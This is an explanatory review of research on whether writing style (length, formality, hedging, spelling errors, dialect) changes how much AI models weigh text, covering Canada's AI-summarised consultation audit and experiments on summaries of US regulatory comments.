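# How writing style affects whose input an AI model takes into account

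## The claim and how it can be tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now process a great deal of writing that only people used to read. Governments use them to summarise public comments on proposed rules, and companies use them to rank documents, grade answers and sort feedback. Researchers have begun to ask whether these models give less weight to writing that is short, informal, hesitant, misspelt or in dialect than to polished prose with the same message. If they do, then writing style affects whose views reach officials and whose preferences shape later models.

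Public consultations are a clear example of the question, because governments now use AI to analyze the responses. The UK's Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations a year, and a single one can bring in more than 100,000 free-text responses. Horton (2026), in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload*, reported that a tool built with Google Cloud has cut the analysis from months to hours. Another British tool extracts topics from responses and presents them in dashboards for policy makers, according to *Consult*, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's record of the tool. Its full rollout across government is due in 2027. Many of the responses such tools receive are short. In the European Union's consultation on its planned Digital Fairness Act, 94.1% of the 4,325 responses were short entries in a web form, according to *Traceable by Design* (2026).

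### Three commenters, one complaint

Suppose three people answer a consultation on subscription contracts. One writes a formal paragraph:

> I object to the practice, now common among subscription services, of accepting new customers through a website but requiring existing customers to telephone to cancel. I think this difference is unreasonable and places an unfair burden on the consumer.

Another writes, "I could be wrong, but I think you can sign up online and then probably have to phone to cancel, which seems a bit unfair." The last writes, "signed up online, gotta phone to cancel, ridiculous".

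All three comments object to the same thing, but a model could treat them differently at several points. A summary of several thousand responses has room for perhaps a dozen topics, and it might include the complaint if it is written as a paragraph but not if it is only eight words long. An official might then search the responses for "unfair cancellation terms". A ranking model orders the results, and the official may stop after the first page. The eight-word comment might not appear there because, unlike the other two, it shares no exact word with the query.

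Some systems also score or sort comments before anyone reads them. *All Public Voices Are Equal, But Are Some More Equal Than Others* (Kim, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the US Department of Justice called Docketscope, which picks out the substantive arguments that agencies must by law consider. A model doing this could let the paragraph through and leave out the eight words.

Writing style can also affect whose input is used as training data, though this is less visible. Suppose the three had complained to an AI company about its chatbot. If the company uses a model to choose which feedback to train on, a comment the model discards won't affect how the next version of the chatbot behaves.

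### Terms

*Content* is what a text claims, asks or reports. *Style* is how the writer expresses it: length, formality, confidence, dialect, spelling. Wibisono and Wang (2026) make a similar distinction in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*. In their example of a university course description, the topic and prerequisites are content, while the formality and level of detail are style.

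The *weight* of a text is how much it changes a model's output. The most direct way to measure it is to remove the text and run the model again. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) similarly defines a passage as influential if removing it would substantially affect what the model generates. But when three people in a consultation make the same complaint, removing any one of their comments may change nothing, because the other two still make the same point. Experimenters can avoid this problem by keeping the comment, changing its style and checking whether the output changes.

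Weight in this sense is different from the "attention weights" inside a transformer, the design behind most current language models. Attention weights govern how the model combines information from different words, but they do not reliably show which words mattered to the output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that they were often uncorrelated with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different attention patterns could yield the same prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached the milder conclusion that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe guide. A comment could therefore receive plenty of attention without affecting the summary.

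An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Search systems use embeddings to match documents to a query, and researchers use them to measure how similar a comment is to a summary. This measure depends on the quality of the embedding, which may respond to style as well as meaning.

An *LLM judge* is a language model used to grade or compare texts. In *pointwise* judging it grades one text by itself, and in *pairwise* judging it chooses between two. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) adds a *listwise* form for more than two. The distinction matters because a slight preference for polished prose may barely change a grade out of ten but still decide a close pairwise comparison.

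A *preference label* records that a rater preferred one model answer to another. Developers use many such labels to train a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer's quality. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), they then adjust a language model so that its answers score highly. Developers can also use a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several answers or to compare finished models. A reward model's bias toward a particular style can carry over to whatever it helps train or select.

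### Kinds of study

An audit compares the inputs and outputs of a system that an institution actually used. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, did this for Canada's consultation on its AI strategy. Audits examine real writing and real decisions, but they can't easily establish causes. People who write briefly may also want different things from people who write at length, and an auditor can adjust only for differences that show up in the data. For example, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) reports that summaries by language models tend to under-represent minority stances. If people with those stances also write more briefly, an audit could find that brief writers are under-represented when the cause is their opinions, not their style.

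Experiments with *content-preserving rewrites* address this problem. The researcher rewrites a text in a different style, aiming to keep the content the same, then gives the model both versions and compares the results. The writer's opinions cannot explain a difference, since both versions express the same ones. Kim and colleagues used a similar design, in which they kept each comment's text fixed and varied only the name and occupation of its supposed author. In a separate arm, they inserted spelling and grammar errors at a rate of about two per hundred words. Experiments this controlled usually differ somewhat from real conditions. Their sample included only comments of at least 50 words, so of the three comments above, only the formal paragraph would have qualified.

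Rewriting can also confound a comparison, because language models usually do it and they change more than the researcher asks. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for reward models. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a reward model favours positive film reviews over negative ones, and the negative reviews happen to contain more typos. Comparing the average scores of the two groups mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos. Having a model flip the sentiment of each review does not fix this. GPT-4o, the rewriter used in the paper, nearly always corrected typos as well, so the researcher would be comparing originals that contain typos with rewrites that don't.

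Their answer was to rewrite twice. Take a positive review y. The model rewrites it as a negative one, y′, and then rewrites y′ as a positive one, y″. The estimate of the effect is the average of

R(y″) − R(y′)

where R is the score from the reward model. Both texts have now gone through the rewriter, so the typo correction affects both and drops out. The proof that this works rests on two assumptions: that the rewriter's unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add to the score independently of the attribute under study. Both are reasonable for sentiment and typos. Length is harder. A model that has to turn eight words into a paragraph must find something to put there, perhaps a reason or an example, while a model that shortens a paragraph has no such need. The unintended changes then run in step with the direction, and a second rewrite will not reliably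 cancel them.

Benchmark tests run many rankers or reward models on the same texts, often pairs in which the researcher already knows which text should rank higher. They show how widespread an effect is and how much it varies between models, but not what happens when an institution uses a model as part of a longer process with human checks. Studies of training data examine who supplies preference labels and which styles those people reward. They can identify a likely source of a bias, but they don't show that any particular model has learned it.

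To try a remedy, researchers change something, such as the model's instructions or the form of the input, and measure whether the gap closes. These trials can also help identify the cause. If the gap disappears when researchers fix a flaw in the test without changing the model, the flaw caused the gap.

### Why style and content are hard to separate

Even the three invented comments differ slightly in content. The formal paragraph adds a factual claim with the words "now common among subscription services". The eight-word comment reads as a report of something that happened to its writer, while the formal paragraph does not. A model that treated the two differently might be responding to either of these differences rather than to style.

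Longer texts usually say more. Wibisono and Wang's definition counts "terse or detailed" as a matter of style, which may be adequate for a course catalogue, but in a consultation the details can be the evidence. Hedges raise a similar problem. A *hedge* is a phrase such as "I think" or "probably" that lowers the writer's commitment to a claim. Some hedges are only polite, but others convey information. A person who writes "you probably have to phone" may not have tried to cancel, and deleting "probably" would misreport what that person knows. Whether style can be separated from content "remains an open research question", according to *Text Style Transfer* (2020), a review of methods for rewriting text in another style. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) allows that complete separation may not be possible.

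The practical risk is attributing to style an effect that comes from content. *Content vs. Form* (Kunievsky and Pertusi, 2026) measured how large that mistake could be in one setting, persuasive essays by American school students. Students from better-off families scored 0.67 points higher on a six-point scale. Kunievsky and Pertusi trained statistical models to imitate the human graders, had a language model produce several rewrites of each essay, and used the predicted scores to split the gap. About 69% of it came from content, 26% from style and 5% from differences in how graders scored the two groups. Attributing the whole gap to style would therefore overstate the style effect almost fourfold, though style's share is still substantial. This split assumes that content and style contribute separately to a score and that their effects add up, which is doubtful where clumsy wording makes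 a good argument hard to follow.

Measuring style has the same problem, because a program that labels texts as formal or informal may be responding to their subject. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Style or Content?* using parallel translations of the Bible, which let them control how much content the styles shared. Classifiers trained on styles that shared little content performed worse when they could no longer use content to tell the styles apart. A study that uses such a classifier to sort comments by formality may be sorting them partly by topic.

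### When unequal weight is a fault

A comment that adds evidence or a workable alternative should count for more in a list of arguments than one that adds neither, so equal treatment cannot mean that every comment has the same effect. Kim and colleagues note that agencies value comments that engage with the proposal and offer concrete alternatives. US courts can also strike down a rule if the agency ignored significant comments.

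A usable test adapts *counterfactual fairness*, the principle behind the experiment by Kim and colleagues, which holds that a decision is fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. Here, writing style replaces the demographic group. Giving two texts unequal weight is a fault if they make the same claims, offer the same evidence and express the same confidence. If they differ in any of these, unequal weight may be proper, but it should be in proportion to the difference. For example, a summary may report a hedged complaint as tentative, but leaving the complaint out because of the hedge is harder to defend.

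What counts as different treatment depends on the task. A tally of opinion should count each of the three commenters once. A list of arguments can cover all three with a single sentence about cancelling by phone without disadvantaging anyone, provided that the sentence would also have appeared if only the eight-word comment had come in. More generally, Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman, computer scientists at Harvard, write in ETHOS's *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025) that deciding what is salient takes judgement, and that information one task does not need may be essential to another. They also argue that omissions do more harm than clutter, because a reader can skip an irrelevant line but has no way to notice a missing one.

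Human readers are not a neutral standard either. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) observes that deliberative forums often favour formal reasoning over personal stories. The graders whose scores Kunievsky and Pertusi modelled rewarded style as well as substance. A model could fail the fairness test and still do no worse than the officials who used to read the comments, so separate evidence is needed to judge whether it is fair and whether it is an improvement.

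The styles at issue differ in how much content they carry. Spelling errors carry almost none, as long as the words remain recognisable, so any large penalty for them is suspect. Informality carries little more, although a formal version is often longer, and the extra words can add new claims. Short responses nearly always leave out some information, and hedging changes the confidence that the writer reports. Brevity and hedging can also have opposite effects. In Mahajan's audit, short responses fared worse than longer ones, while hedged responses fared slightly better than unhedged ones.

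Dialect also needs separate treatment. African American Language (AAL), the variety of English that much of this research examines, has its own consistent grammar, so a test that treats its features as errors misdescribes them. Unlike a typo, AAL also identifies a social group, and a penalty for using it would fall on the same people each time they wrote.

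## An audit of Canada's AI-summarised consultation

In October 2025 the Canadian government asked the public what its next AI strategy should contain, then used language models to help summarise the answers. Because the government also published the answers, outsiders could check the summaries against them. Mahajan did this for two of the consultation's eight topics. The official summaries matched the responses of some groups of AI critics much less closely than they matched other responses, and they matched short responses a little less closely than long ones. The method has serious weaknesses, and it gives only weak evidence that writing style caused these differences.

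### The consultation

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal ministry, ran the consultation from 1 to 31 October. More than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 responses to 26 questions, according to ISED's official report, *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). The consultation was the largest in the ministry's history. About 83% of respondents answered as individuals and the rest for organisations. Most questions asked how to do something, such as build public trust in AI or improve AI literacy. None of those on trust or education asked whether Canada should want more AI.

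The ministry analysed the responses with SimpleSurvey, a survey tool that picks out keywords, topics and sentiment, and with a classification pipeline it built from four language models: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. The models cleaned the responses and sorted them into themes and subthemes. Human reviewers checked the results at several stages, and the ministry reports a success rate of at least 90% for sorting responses into specific intents. Staff then drafted the report from the pipeline's output, with parts "paraphrased or taken directly" from it.

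This is more than most governments disclose, but it leaves gaps. The technology news site BetaKit noted in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* that the ministry did not publish its prompts or explain how it defined a successful classification. The political scientist Blair Attard-Frost pointed out in *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that outsiders can't tell which sentences a model wrote or how staff checked them. An audit of the published text therefore tests the models and officials together, and if a view is missing, either could have dropped it. The 90% figure doesn't help much here, because a response can be put in the right category and still have no effect on the final wording.

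Some people were missing from the consultation before any model processed the responses. The law professor Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, observed that a one-month deadline favours people with time and resources, and that a group of critics had announced a boycott. Scassa also praised the ministry for publishing the raw responses immediately, which spared outside researchers from having to file access requests and wait. The official report came out on 2 February 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The strategy, "AI for All", followed in June, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Canada Prime Minister Mark Carney announces questionable national AI strategy*.

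### How the audit measured coverage

The audit looked at education and skills ("Education" below) and at safe AI systems and public trust ("Trust"). Each topic had three questions, and Mahajan joined each person's answers on a topic into a single text. He then removed texts of fewer than five words (91 on each topic), texts in French (71 and 83), near-duplicates and off-topic texts. This left 2,496 responses on Education and 2,757 on Trust. The data therefore leaves out the shortest responses, which matter most to a study of brevity.

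The official report summarises each topic in six sentences. The Trust summary begins by stating that public trust depends on transparency, accountability and robust governance, and ends by noting that many respondents were strongly sceptical of generative AI and wanted strict regulation. The Education summary calls for broad digital literacy and advanced training for specialists, and lists job losses, environmental harm and "cognitive dependency" among people's concerns.

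Mahajan used an OpenAI model to compute an embedding of every response and every summary sentence. Each person then received a *coverage score*:

c(i) = max over j of cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of person i's text and sⱼ is the embedding of summary sentence j, with j running from 1 to 6. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. A person's score is the similarity between their text and the closest of the six summary sentences. The average score was 0.514 on Education and 0.533 on Trust.

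For comparison, Mahajan drew six responses at random, treated them as the summary, and recalculated everyone's score. Across 2,000 draws, the average score was 0.565 on Education and 0.579 on Trust. The official summaries scored about 9% and 8% lower, and Mahajan concludes that they represented the public worse than six random responses would have.

The gap is less unusual than the audit suggests. The random draws had standard deviations of 0.024 and 0.022, so each official summary was about 2.1 standard deviations below the average draw. If the draws follow a bell curve, nearly one in fifty would do as badly. That is unusual, but much more likely than the less than one in a thousand that the audit reports. The gap is smaller on the audit's second measure, the Wasserstein distance, which treats the responses and the summary sentences as two clouds of points and calculates how far one would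 have to move the first to turn it into the second. By this measure, the Education summary was 1.6 standard deviations worse than the average draw. The Trust summary was only 0.8 worse, which is well within the normal range.

Random responses also have two advantages unrelated to how well they represent people. They answer the same questions in the same everyday language as the other responses, while the official sentences are in policy prose. Each random response is also a person's whole text, covering up to three questions, while an official sentence makes only one or two points. Mahajan describes a test for the difference in language, in which a model rewrites the official summary in a neutral style and the new version is scored, but reports figures only for the other comparison summaries.

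### Who fell below the cut-off

The audit is best known for reporting that the summaries "effectively excluded" 16.9% of respondents on Education and 15.3% on Trust. It counts a respondent as excluded if their coverage score is more than one standard deviation below the average, but about 16% of any bell-shaped distribution lies that far below its average. If a better summary raised everyone's score by the same amount, the cut-off would rise too, and the same people would count as excluded.

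Mahajan also tried other cut-offs, and the results are close to what a bell curve would produce whatever the summary contained:

| Distance of cut-off below the average | Education | Trust | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 31.8% | 26.4% | 30.9% |
| 1 standard deviation | 16.9% | 15.3% | 15.9% |
| 2 standard deviations | 1.6% | 4.6% | 2.3% |

Twice as many people as expected had very low scores in the Trust column, which is the only notable departure from the expected results. The overall percentages are otherwise almost no help in judging the quality of the summaries.

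Differences between groups are more informative, because the cut-off is the same for everyone on a topic. In the audit, an algorithm grouped responses with similar embeddings into nine clusters on Education and seven on Trust. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then read the ten responses closest to each cluster's centre and gave the cluster a name. In a Trust cluster named "Distrust in technology and oversight", 88.1% of the 193 people fell below the cut-off. The share was 78.6% of the 173 people in an Education cluster of responses criticising educational technology, 40.3% in a cluster of responses opposing AI in society, and zero in the cluster about workforce skills.

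Mahajan reads this as the exclusion of dissent, and the differences are too large to dismiss. The same clusters also scored badly when he repeated the analysis with two other embedding models. But some of the other results don't fit his reading well. On Education, only 0.7% of the cluster named "Scepticism towards AI in education" fell below the cut-off. On Trust, 50.2% of "Trust through Transparency and Regulation" fell below it, even though the official summary mentions transparency first. Either the summary failed to represent half of the people in that cluster, or the coverage score missed a match that a human reader would have seen.

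Critics could also score low without any bias in the models. The ministry organised its summary around questions about how to build trust and teach AI skills, and a person who answers that AI does not belong in schools is rejecting the question. A summary should still record that answer, but officials writing the whole text by hand might have left it out too.

People excluded on one topic were more likely to be excluded on the other. Of the 2,392 people who responded on both, 154 fell below the cut-off both times, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Of those excluded on one topic, 39% were also excluded on the other, compared with 9% of everyone else (an odds ratio of 6.65). Mahajan takes this as evidence that exclusion depends partly on the person, including how they write. That may be right, but people's opinions also carry over between topics, as their style does. Someone who wants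 AI kept out of schools, for example, will probably also respond negatively when asked how to build trust in it.

### Short, assertive and hedged responses

The audit then estimated how much particular features of a response changed its coverage score. It counted a response as "short" if it was in the shortest fifth. It counted a response as "assertive" if it used words from a fixed list, such as "must" and "essential", at a higher rate than the median response, and as "hedged" if it did the same with listed words such as "perhaps" and "I think".

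| Feature | Education | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Short | −0.039 | −0.037 |
| Assertive | +0.023 | +0.025 |
| Hedged | +0.003 | +0.014 |

The penalty for brevity is about a third of a standard deviation. In a bell-shaped distribution, that would move a response from the middle to about the 37th percentile. Opinion mattered much more. The average score in the cluster that criticised educational technology was 0.189 below the overall Education average, a gap almost five times as large as the brevity penalty. Hedging was not penalised. Mahajan calls this surprising and suggests that policy summaries may themselves use cautious language. His discussion section describes people who use "direct rather than hedged language" as worse off, which contradicts his estimates for assertive wording.

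The audit used a *doubly robust* method to adjust for other differences between short and long responses. One model predicts what each response would score if it were short and if it were not. Another predicts how likely each response is to be short, given its other features. The method takes the average difference between the first model's two predictions, then corrects it using that model's errors on the actual scores. Errors count for more when a response resembles those in the other group, such as a short response whose other features are typical of long ones. The method is called doubly robust because its estimate is reliable if either model is right.

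The guarantee holds only under certain conditions, and the audit does not meet two of them. First, the models must adjust for anything that affects both the style of a response and its score. They included word count, number of sentences, rates of hedging and assertive words, and distance from the centre of the nearest cluster. They did not include which cluster a response belonged to, although the audit found that this was the main influence on coverage. Part of the brevity penalty may therefore reflect opinion. Mahajan acknowledges that he had no data on respondents' education, expertise or first language, and for this reason he does not call the estimates strictly causal.

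The second condition is that the two groups must overlap. Isolating the effect of being short requires comparing short and longer responses that are alike in every feature the models adjust for. But word count is one of those features, and every response in the shortest fifth has fewer words than every response outside it. No suitable pairs exist, so the estimate depends on the models extrapolating beyond the data. The same is true of hedging and assertiveness, because the models adjust for the rates that define those groups. That adjustment may have removed much of any real effect, so the tiny figure for hedging on Education is hard to interpret.

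A simpler regression in the audit supports the direction of the length effect, though it does not show why longer responses scored higher. An increase of one standard deviation in word count was associated with a coverage score 0.025 higher on Education and 0.026 higher on Trust. For responses that were both short and far from the centre of their cluster, the combined penalty was smaller than the sum of the two separate penalties on Education, but larger on Trust.

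The word lists add some noise. "Could" counts as a hedge, so "Canada could fund libraries" would register as hedged although it is a plain suggestion. "Critical" counts as assertive, so a response about "critical thinking" may have been counted as assertive too. Such a response would match the Education summary, which has a sentence on critical thinking, because of its content. This can't explain the whole effect, since assertive responses did equally well on Trust, whose summary doesn't mention critical thinking.

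### What a low score means

Even a perfect estimate of the brevity penalty would only describe coverage scores, and a person can score low even when the summary has treated them fairly. Suppose someone wrote "make these companies show people how it works". The official sentence about transparency covers this, but the two share no important words, and an embedding model might place them fairly far apart. In Mahajan's own example, a summary turns "AI will destroy the teaching profession" into "concerns about job displacement". He accepts that either exclusion or faithful generalisation can produce a low score, and that a low score is a reason to investigate, not proof of exclusion.

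Text length can also affect embeddings directly. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. With the embedding model BGE, the average similarity between comments rose from 0.452 at ten words to 0.612 at 150, although the people and subjects stayed the same. A researcher who saw only the scores could easily have mistaken a change in length for a change in opinion. Cutting a comment does remove some of its content, and this experiment compared comments with each other, while the audit compared them with summary sentences. But it shows that short texts can score lower for reasons that have little to do with whether they were left out.

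The effect depends on the model. Liu and Shu also tested all-mpnet-base-v2, which was barely affected by length, with average similarity staying between 0.125 and 0.151. Mahajan used this model as one of two to check his results. It ranked respondents similarly to his main model, with correlations of 0.857 on Education and 0.761 on Trust, so length alone is unlikely to have produced the differences between clusters. But he did not report the brevity penalty under this model, and Liu and Shu did not test the OpenAI model behind his main figures. Recalculating the penalty with all-mpnet-base-v2 would be an easy and useful check.

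The models agreed less well about individuals. They gave 86% to 91% of people the same status, excluded or not, but high agreement is expected because most people are not excluded under any model. If each model excludes about 16% of people, then roughly 55% to 75% of those excluded under one model are also excluded under another. Mahajan released an audit tool with the paper that is meant to let officials use the scores to find overlooked respondents, but they would get a noticeably different list with each model.

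Asking people whether a summary represents them is a more direct test. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* did this with 4,500 people in the United States. Each wrote an opinion on a question and then rated, from 1 to 5, how well an AI summary of other people's answers represented it. Language models made the same ratings, but their correlation with the human ratings never exceeded 0.4. A smaller model trained on the human ratings reached about 0.48. Automatic measures of representation are evidently hard to get right, and nobody has compared the Canadian coverage scores with respondents' own ratings.

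The audit also lacks a human-written summary for comparison. No six-sentence summary, by a person or an AI, can cover everything 2,500 people wrote. Mahajan found that the summaries contained only 13% and 18% of respondents' key phrases, while respondents had used about 80% of the summaries' phrases, and he calls this pattern inconsistent with good-faith compression. But any honest short summary of a large body of text would show the same pattern, because it would draw mostly on the source but have room for only a small part of it. Comparing the AI summaries with six-sentence summaries of the same responses by experienced officials would show how much of the loss is due to AI.

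### What other readers found missing

For *We ran the numbers on Canada’s AI consultation*, BetaKit's journalists drew up lists of keywords for several themes and counted how many of the public responses contained them. Words about economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words about harms in 34.6%. Words about environmental harms appeared in 27% and words about productivity in 21%. The official report mentions all of these subjects but does not give the number of people who raised any of them, so a reader cannot tell that harms came up about as often as benefits. The minister's office did not comment on how the ministry had weighted the responses when BetaKit asked.

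Keyword counts are crude. Someone who used the word "ethical" may have been praising Canada's record, and the counts miss anyone who described a harm in unlisted words. But the report's missing numbers are a fault that readers can detect without a statistical method. Attard-Frost similarly criticised the report for recommending both robust regulation and rapid adoption without indicating how often people asked for each or what to do when they conflict.

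The ministry's report does record disagreement. Its general section describes people as divided between optimism and scepticism, and its section on investment notes that "skepticism runs deep". The audit compared each response only with the six sentences on the same topic, so it could count a critic as excluded even if their view appeared elsewhere in the report.

Mahajan also checked how firmly the report states these objections by having GPT-4o-mini compare each sentence of the Education summary with the responses closest to it. The model classified four of the six sentences as softening what people had written and one as reversing it. The summary favours critical thinking "over narrow technical training", while the nearest respondents wanted the humanities to replace AI-focused training altogether. Repeated runs mostly gave the same classifications, but human readers might not agree with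 them. For Trust, the runs differed too often for the result to be usable.

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, found similar softening in another part of the same report. The government had also appointed a task force of 28 experts, who submitted 32 reports, and the ministry summarised these with the same combination of models and human review. For *An Illusion of Consensus*, Geist gave all 32 to ChatGPT and Perplexity and asked for the main themes and disagreements. Some experts wanted regulation quickly, while others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian firms. The official summary presents trust as a shared goal. It omits the warnings that Canada was moving too slowly and most of the dispute over regulation.

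Geist's comparison is limited because he also relied on AI summaries, and he specifically asked for disagreements, which the ministry may not have done. Scassa adds that people put a favourable spin on summaries with or without AI. Still, Geist found that disagreements among the task force members were played down too, although these were professors, executives and other specialists writing formal reports. Short or informal writing did not cause that, and whatever did could also explain some of what happened to critics in the public consultation.

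## Experiments on summaries of public comments

The Canadian audit could not fully separate how people wrote from what they thought. Kim and colleagues separated the two better in an experiment on comments about two US environmental rules. Adding spelling and grammar errors barely changed the summaries, and changing the commenter's stated occupation changed them slightly. Summaries were also closer to well-written comments than to poorly written ones, but this finding compares different comments, so either content or style could explain it.

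In that experiment, each comment was summarized separately. Other researchers have studied summaries that cover many texts at once, where including one text leaves less room for the others. They found gaps in how well the summaries represented minority opinions and texts written in dialect, but they did not hold content fixed.

### One comment, 32 authors

Kim and colleagues downloaded 9,438 comments on two proposals, one from the Department of the Interior about environmental reviews and one from the Environmental Protection Agency about repealing greenhouse gas standards for power plants. They removed 6,923 near-copies and 498 comments of fewer than 50 words. They then sampled 182 of the remaining comments, 143 of which opposed the proposal they addressed.

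They then deleted anything that revealed who had written each comment and gave it a new author. Each version opened with "My name is", a name and an occupation, and closed with "Sincerely" and the name. They used sixteen names, two for each gender in each of four racial groups, and two occupations, financial analyst and street vendor. These occupations are far apart in surveys of job prestige, and neither has an obvious connection with environmental rules. This made 32 versions of every comment, plus one with no author.

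Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta summarised each version. US agencies can use all eight through authorised cloud services, though newer models have since overtaken them. The main instruction was only "Summarize this public comment". Including the error tests and repeat runs, the experiment produced over 106,000 summaries.

Software scored every summary on tone, reading level in US school grades, length relative to the original comment, and similarity to that comment. Similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of the summary and the comment. Kim and colleagues treat it as the most important measure because it should fall when a summary drops or distorts an argument. No human readers judged whether the summaries preserved the arguments.

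### The street vendor and the financial analyst

| Measure | Street vendor compared with financial analyst | Average of all summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the comment | −0.010 | 0.768 |
| Tone (−1 negative, 1 positive) | +0.028 | −0.249 |
| Length as a share of the comment | −0.003 | 0.552 |
| Reading level (school grades) | −0.71 | 18.3 |

Summaries for the street vendor were about 1% less similar to the comment and 0.7 grade levels simpler. All eight models showed the similarity gap, which ranged from roughly 0.9% for Google's models to 1.3% for Anthropic's. When Kim and colleagues tried two other instructions on 25 of the comments, the gaps in similarity and reading level appeared again. The gaps in tone and length were less stable.

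Gender had no detectable effect on any measure. Race had tiny effects on tone and length, but they disappeared under the other instructions and depended on the particular name. Three of the four Asian names changed the summaries more than the average name did, but the fourth, Hung Nguyen, did not. Sixteen names are too few to rule out a broader pattern, but these results give little reason to expect a large one.

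Kim and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate high-status jobs with credible arguments. Alternatively, the text they learned from may contain more financial analysts than street vendors discussing regulation. A duller explanation could account for part of the gap. The models sometimes repeat the job in the summary, as they did in both of the street vendor cases that the paper prints, and the words themselves affect the scores. The standard formula for reading level is:

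grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

"Financial analyst" has six syllables, three more than "street vendor". In a 100-word summary, mentioning the analyst once instead of the vendor adds 11.8 × 3/100, or 0.35 grades, which is half the reported gap. In a 50-word summary, this substitution would produce the whole gap, even if every other word were identical.

Mentioning a job in the summary could also affect its similarity score. The mention adds something the original comment did not contain, and "street vendor" may lower the score more than "financial analyst" because it is further from regulatory prose. Adding any name and job lowered similarity by about 0.037 on average, more than three times the gap between the two jobs. Deleting the names and jobs from the summaries before scoring them would show how much of the gap remains.

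The paper's most striking example is also weaker evidence than it seems. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarised one submission in detail when no author was given. When the same submission was attributed to Mary Miller, a street vendor, the model wrote that "No further substantive feedback was provided". The second summary is arguably better, because the submission was text from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and not Miller's own feedback. The example also compares a street vendor with no author, so it cannot show that a financial analyst would have fared better.

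### Well-written comments

To study writing quality, Kim and colleagues had two small language models rate each comment from 1 to 5 on five dimensions. When the models differed by two points or more, two people settled the rating. Each additional point in a comment's average rating was associated with a similarity score 0.094 higher, about nine times the gap between the occupations. The ratings accounted for 57% of the variation in similarity scores. Summaries of better-rated comments were also shorter relative to the original comments and harder to read, but did not differ in tone.

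The effects of occupation and quality can't be compared directly, because the occupation test used the same comment throughout, while the quality analysis compared different comments. Summarizing a clear, evidence-based argument more closely is not a sign of unfairness.

Based partly on separate results for the five dimensions, Kim and colleagues conclude that models respond to "argument substance" and not to surface errors. The shares below are derived from the test statistics in their appendix. The shares overlap because comments that score well on one dimension tend to score well on the others.

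| Dimension | What the raters scored | Share of variation in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | Structure, order of ideas, transitions | 63% |
| Content | Clear position, relevance, supporting points | 61% |
| Vocabulary | Range, precision and sophistication of words | 52% |
| Language use | Grammar, variety and complexity of sentences | 46% |
| Mechanics | Spelling, punctuation, capital letters | 17% |

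The paper counts the first four as substance and only mechanics as surface. But vocabulary and language use are mostly style, and organization is partly style. A comment can score high on vocabulary for "sophisticated and precise terminology", while one that makes the same point in plain words can score low. The paper even counts grammar as substance here, although its experiment treats grammar errors as a surface feature. The ratings therefore fit models favouring educated prose just as well as they fit models favouring good arguments.

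Mechanics also mattered more than the conclusion implies. It was clearly associated with similarity in Kim and colleagues' figures (p < 0.001), although they write at one point that it did not influence similarity. This association was weaker than the others, and mechanics was not associated with length or reading level.

The analysis also does not separate quality from length. In the sample, 78 of the 107 shorter comments but only 8 of the 75 longer ones were non-substantive, meaning that they mostly expressed support or opposition without engaging with the policy. The model that related quality to similarity did not adjust for length, so some of the apparent benefit of good writing may come from writing more.

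The similarity score could also favour formal comments directly. Language models usually summarise in formal prose, so a formal comment will resemble its summary in wording as well as meaning, while a casual comment may score lower even if the summary keeps every point. The score was computed with the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2. Text length barely affected this model in Liu and Shu's test, but that test did not vary formality.

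Rewriting the weaker comments without changing their content would help separate these explanations, but the study did not include such rewrites. Its experiment on errors supports a narrower conclusion.

### Added errors

For this experiment, Kim and colleagues took the 94 comments with the lowest quality ratings, roughly half the sample, and made a second version of each. A program added misspellings such as "enviroment", dropped articles, swapped prepositions, and altered capitals, plurals and verb forms. It added 2 to 2.5 errors per hundred words, and people then checked that the text was still easy to understand. The eight models summarised both versions of each comment, attributed to each of the 32 authors in turn, which gave about 24,000 pairs of summaries.

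The average difference in similarity was 0.008 standard deviations. According to the Bayesian analysis, the data were about 40 times more likely if the errors had no effect on similarity than if they had one. Tone and reading level did not change either. Summary length changed by a small but statistically detectable amount, 0.014 standard deviations. The errors had no greater effect for any racial group, gender or occupation.

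This is the best evidence so far that models still summarize a comment faithfully when it has a few typos, and it supports the paper's advice that agencies do not need to correct spelling before using them.

The experiment added few errors, however, about one per 50 words. Kim and colleagues cite research in which native speakers made about four errors per hundred words and second-language writers about seven. They nevertheless expect the reassuring result to extend to second-language writers. That goes beyond the experiment, which used about a third of those writers' error rate and left the comments' sentence structure and almost all of their vocabulary unchanged. It also tested errors only in comments that already had low ratings. A typo might matter more in an otherwise polished comment, although nothing in the results suggests it.

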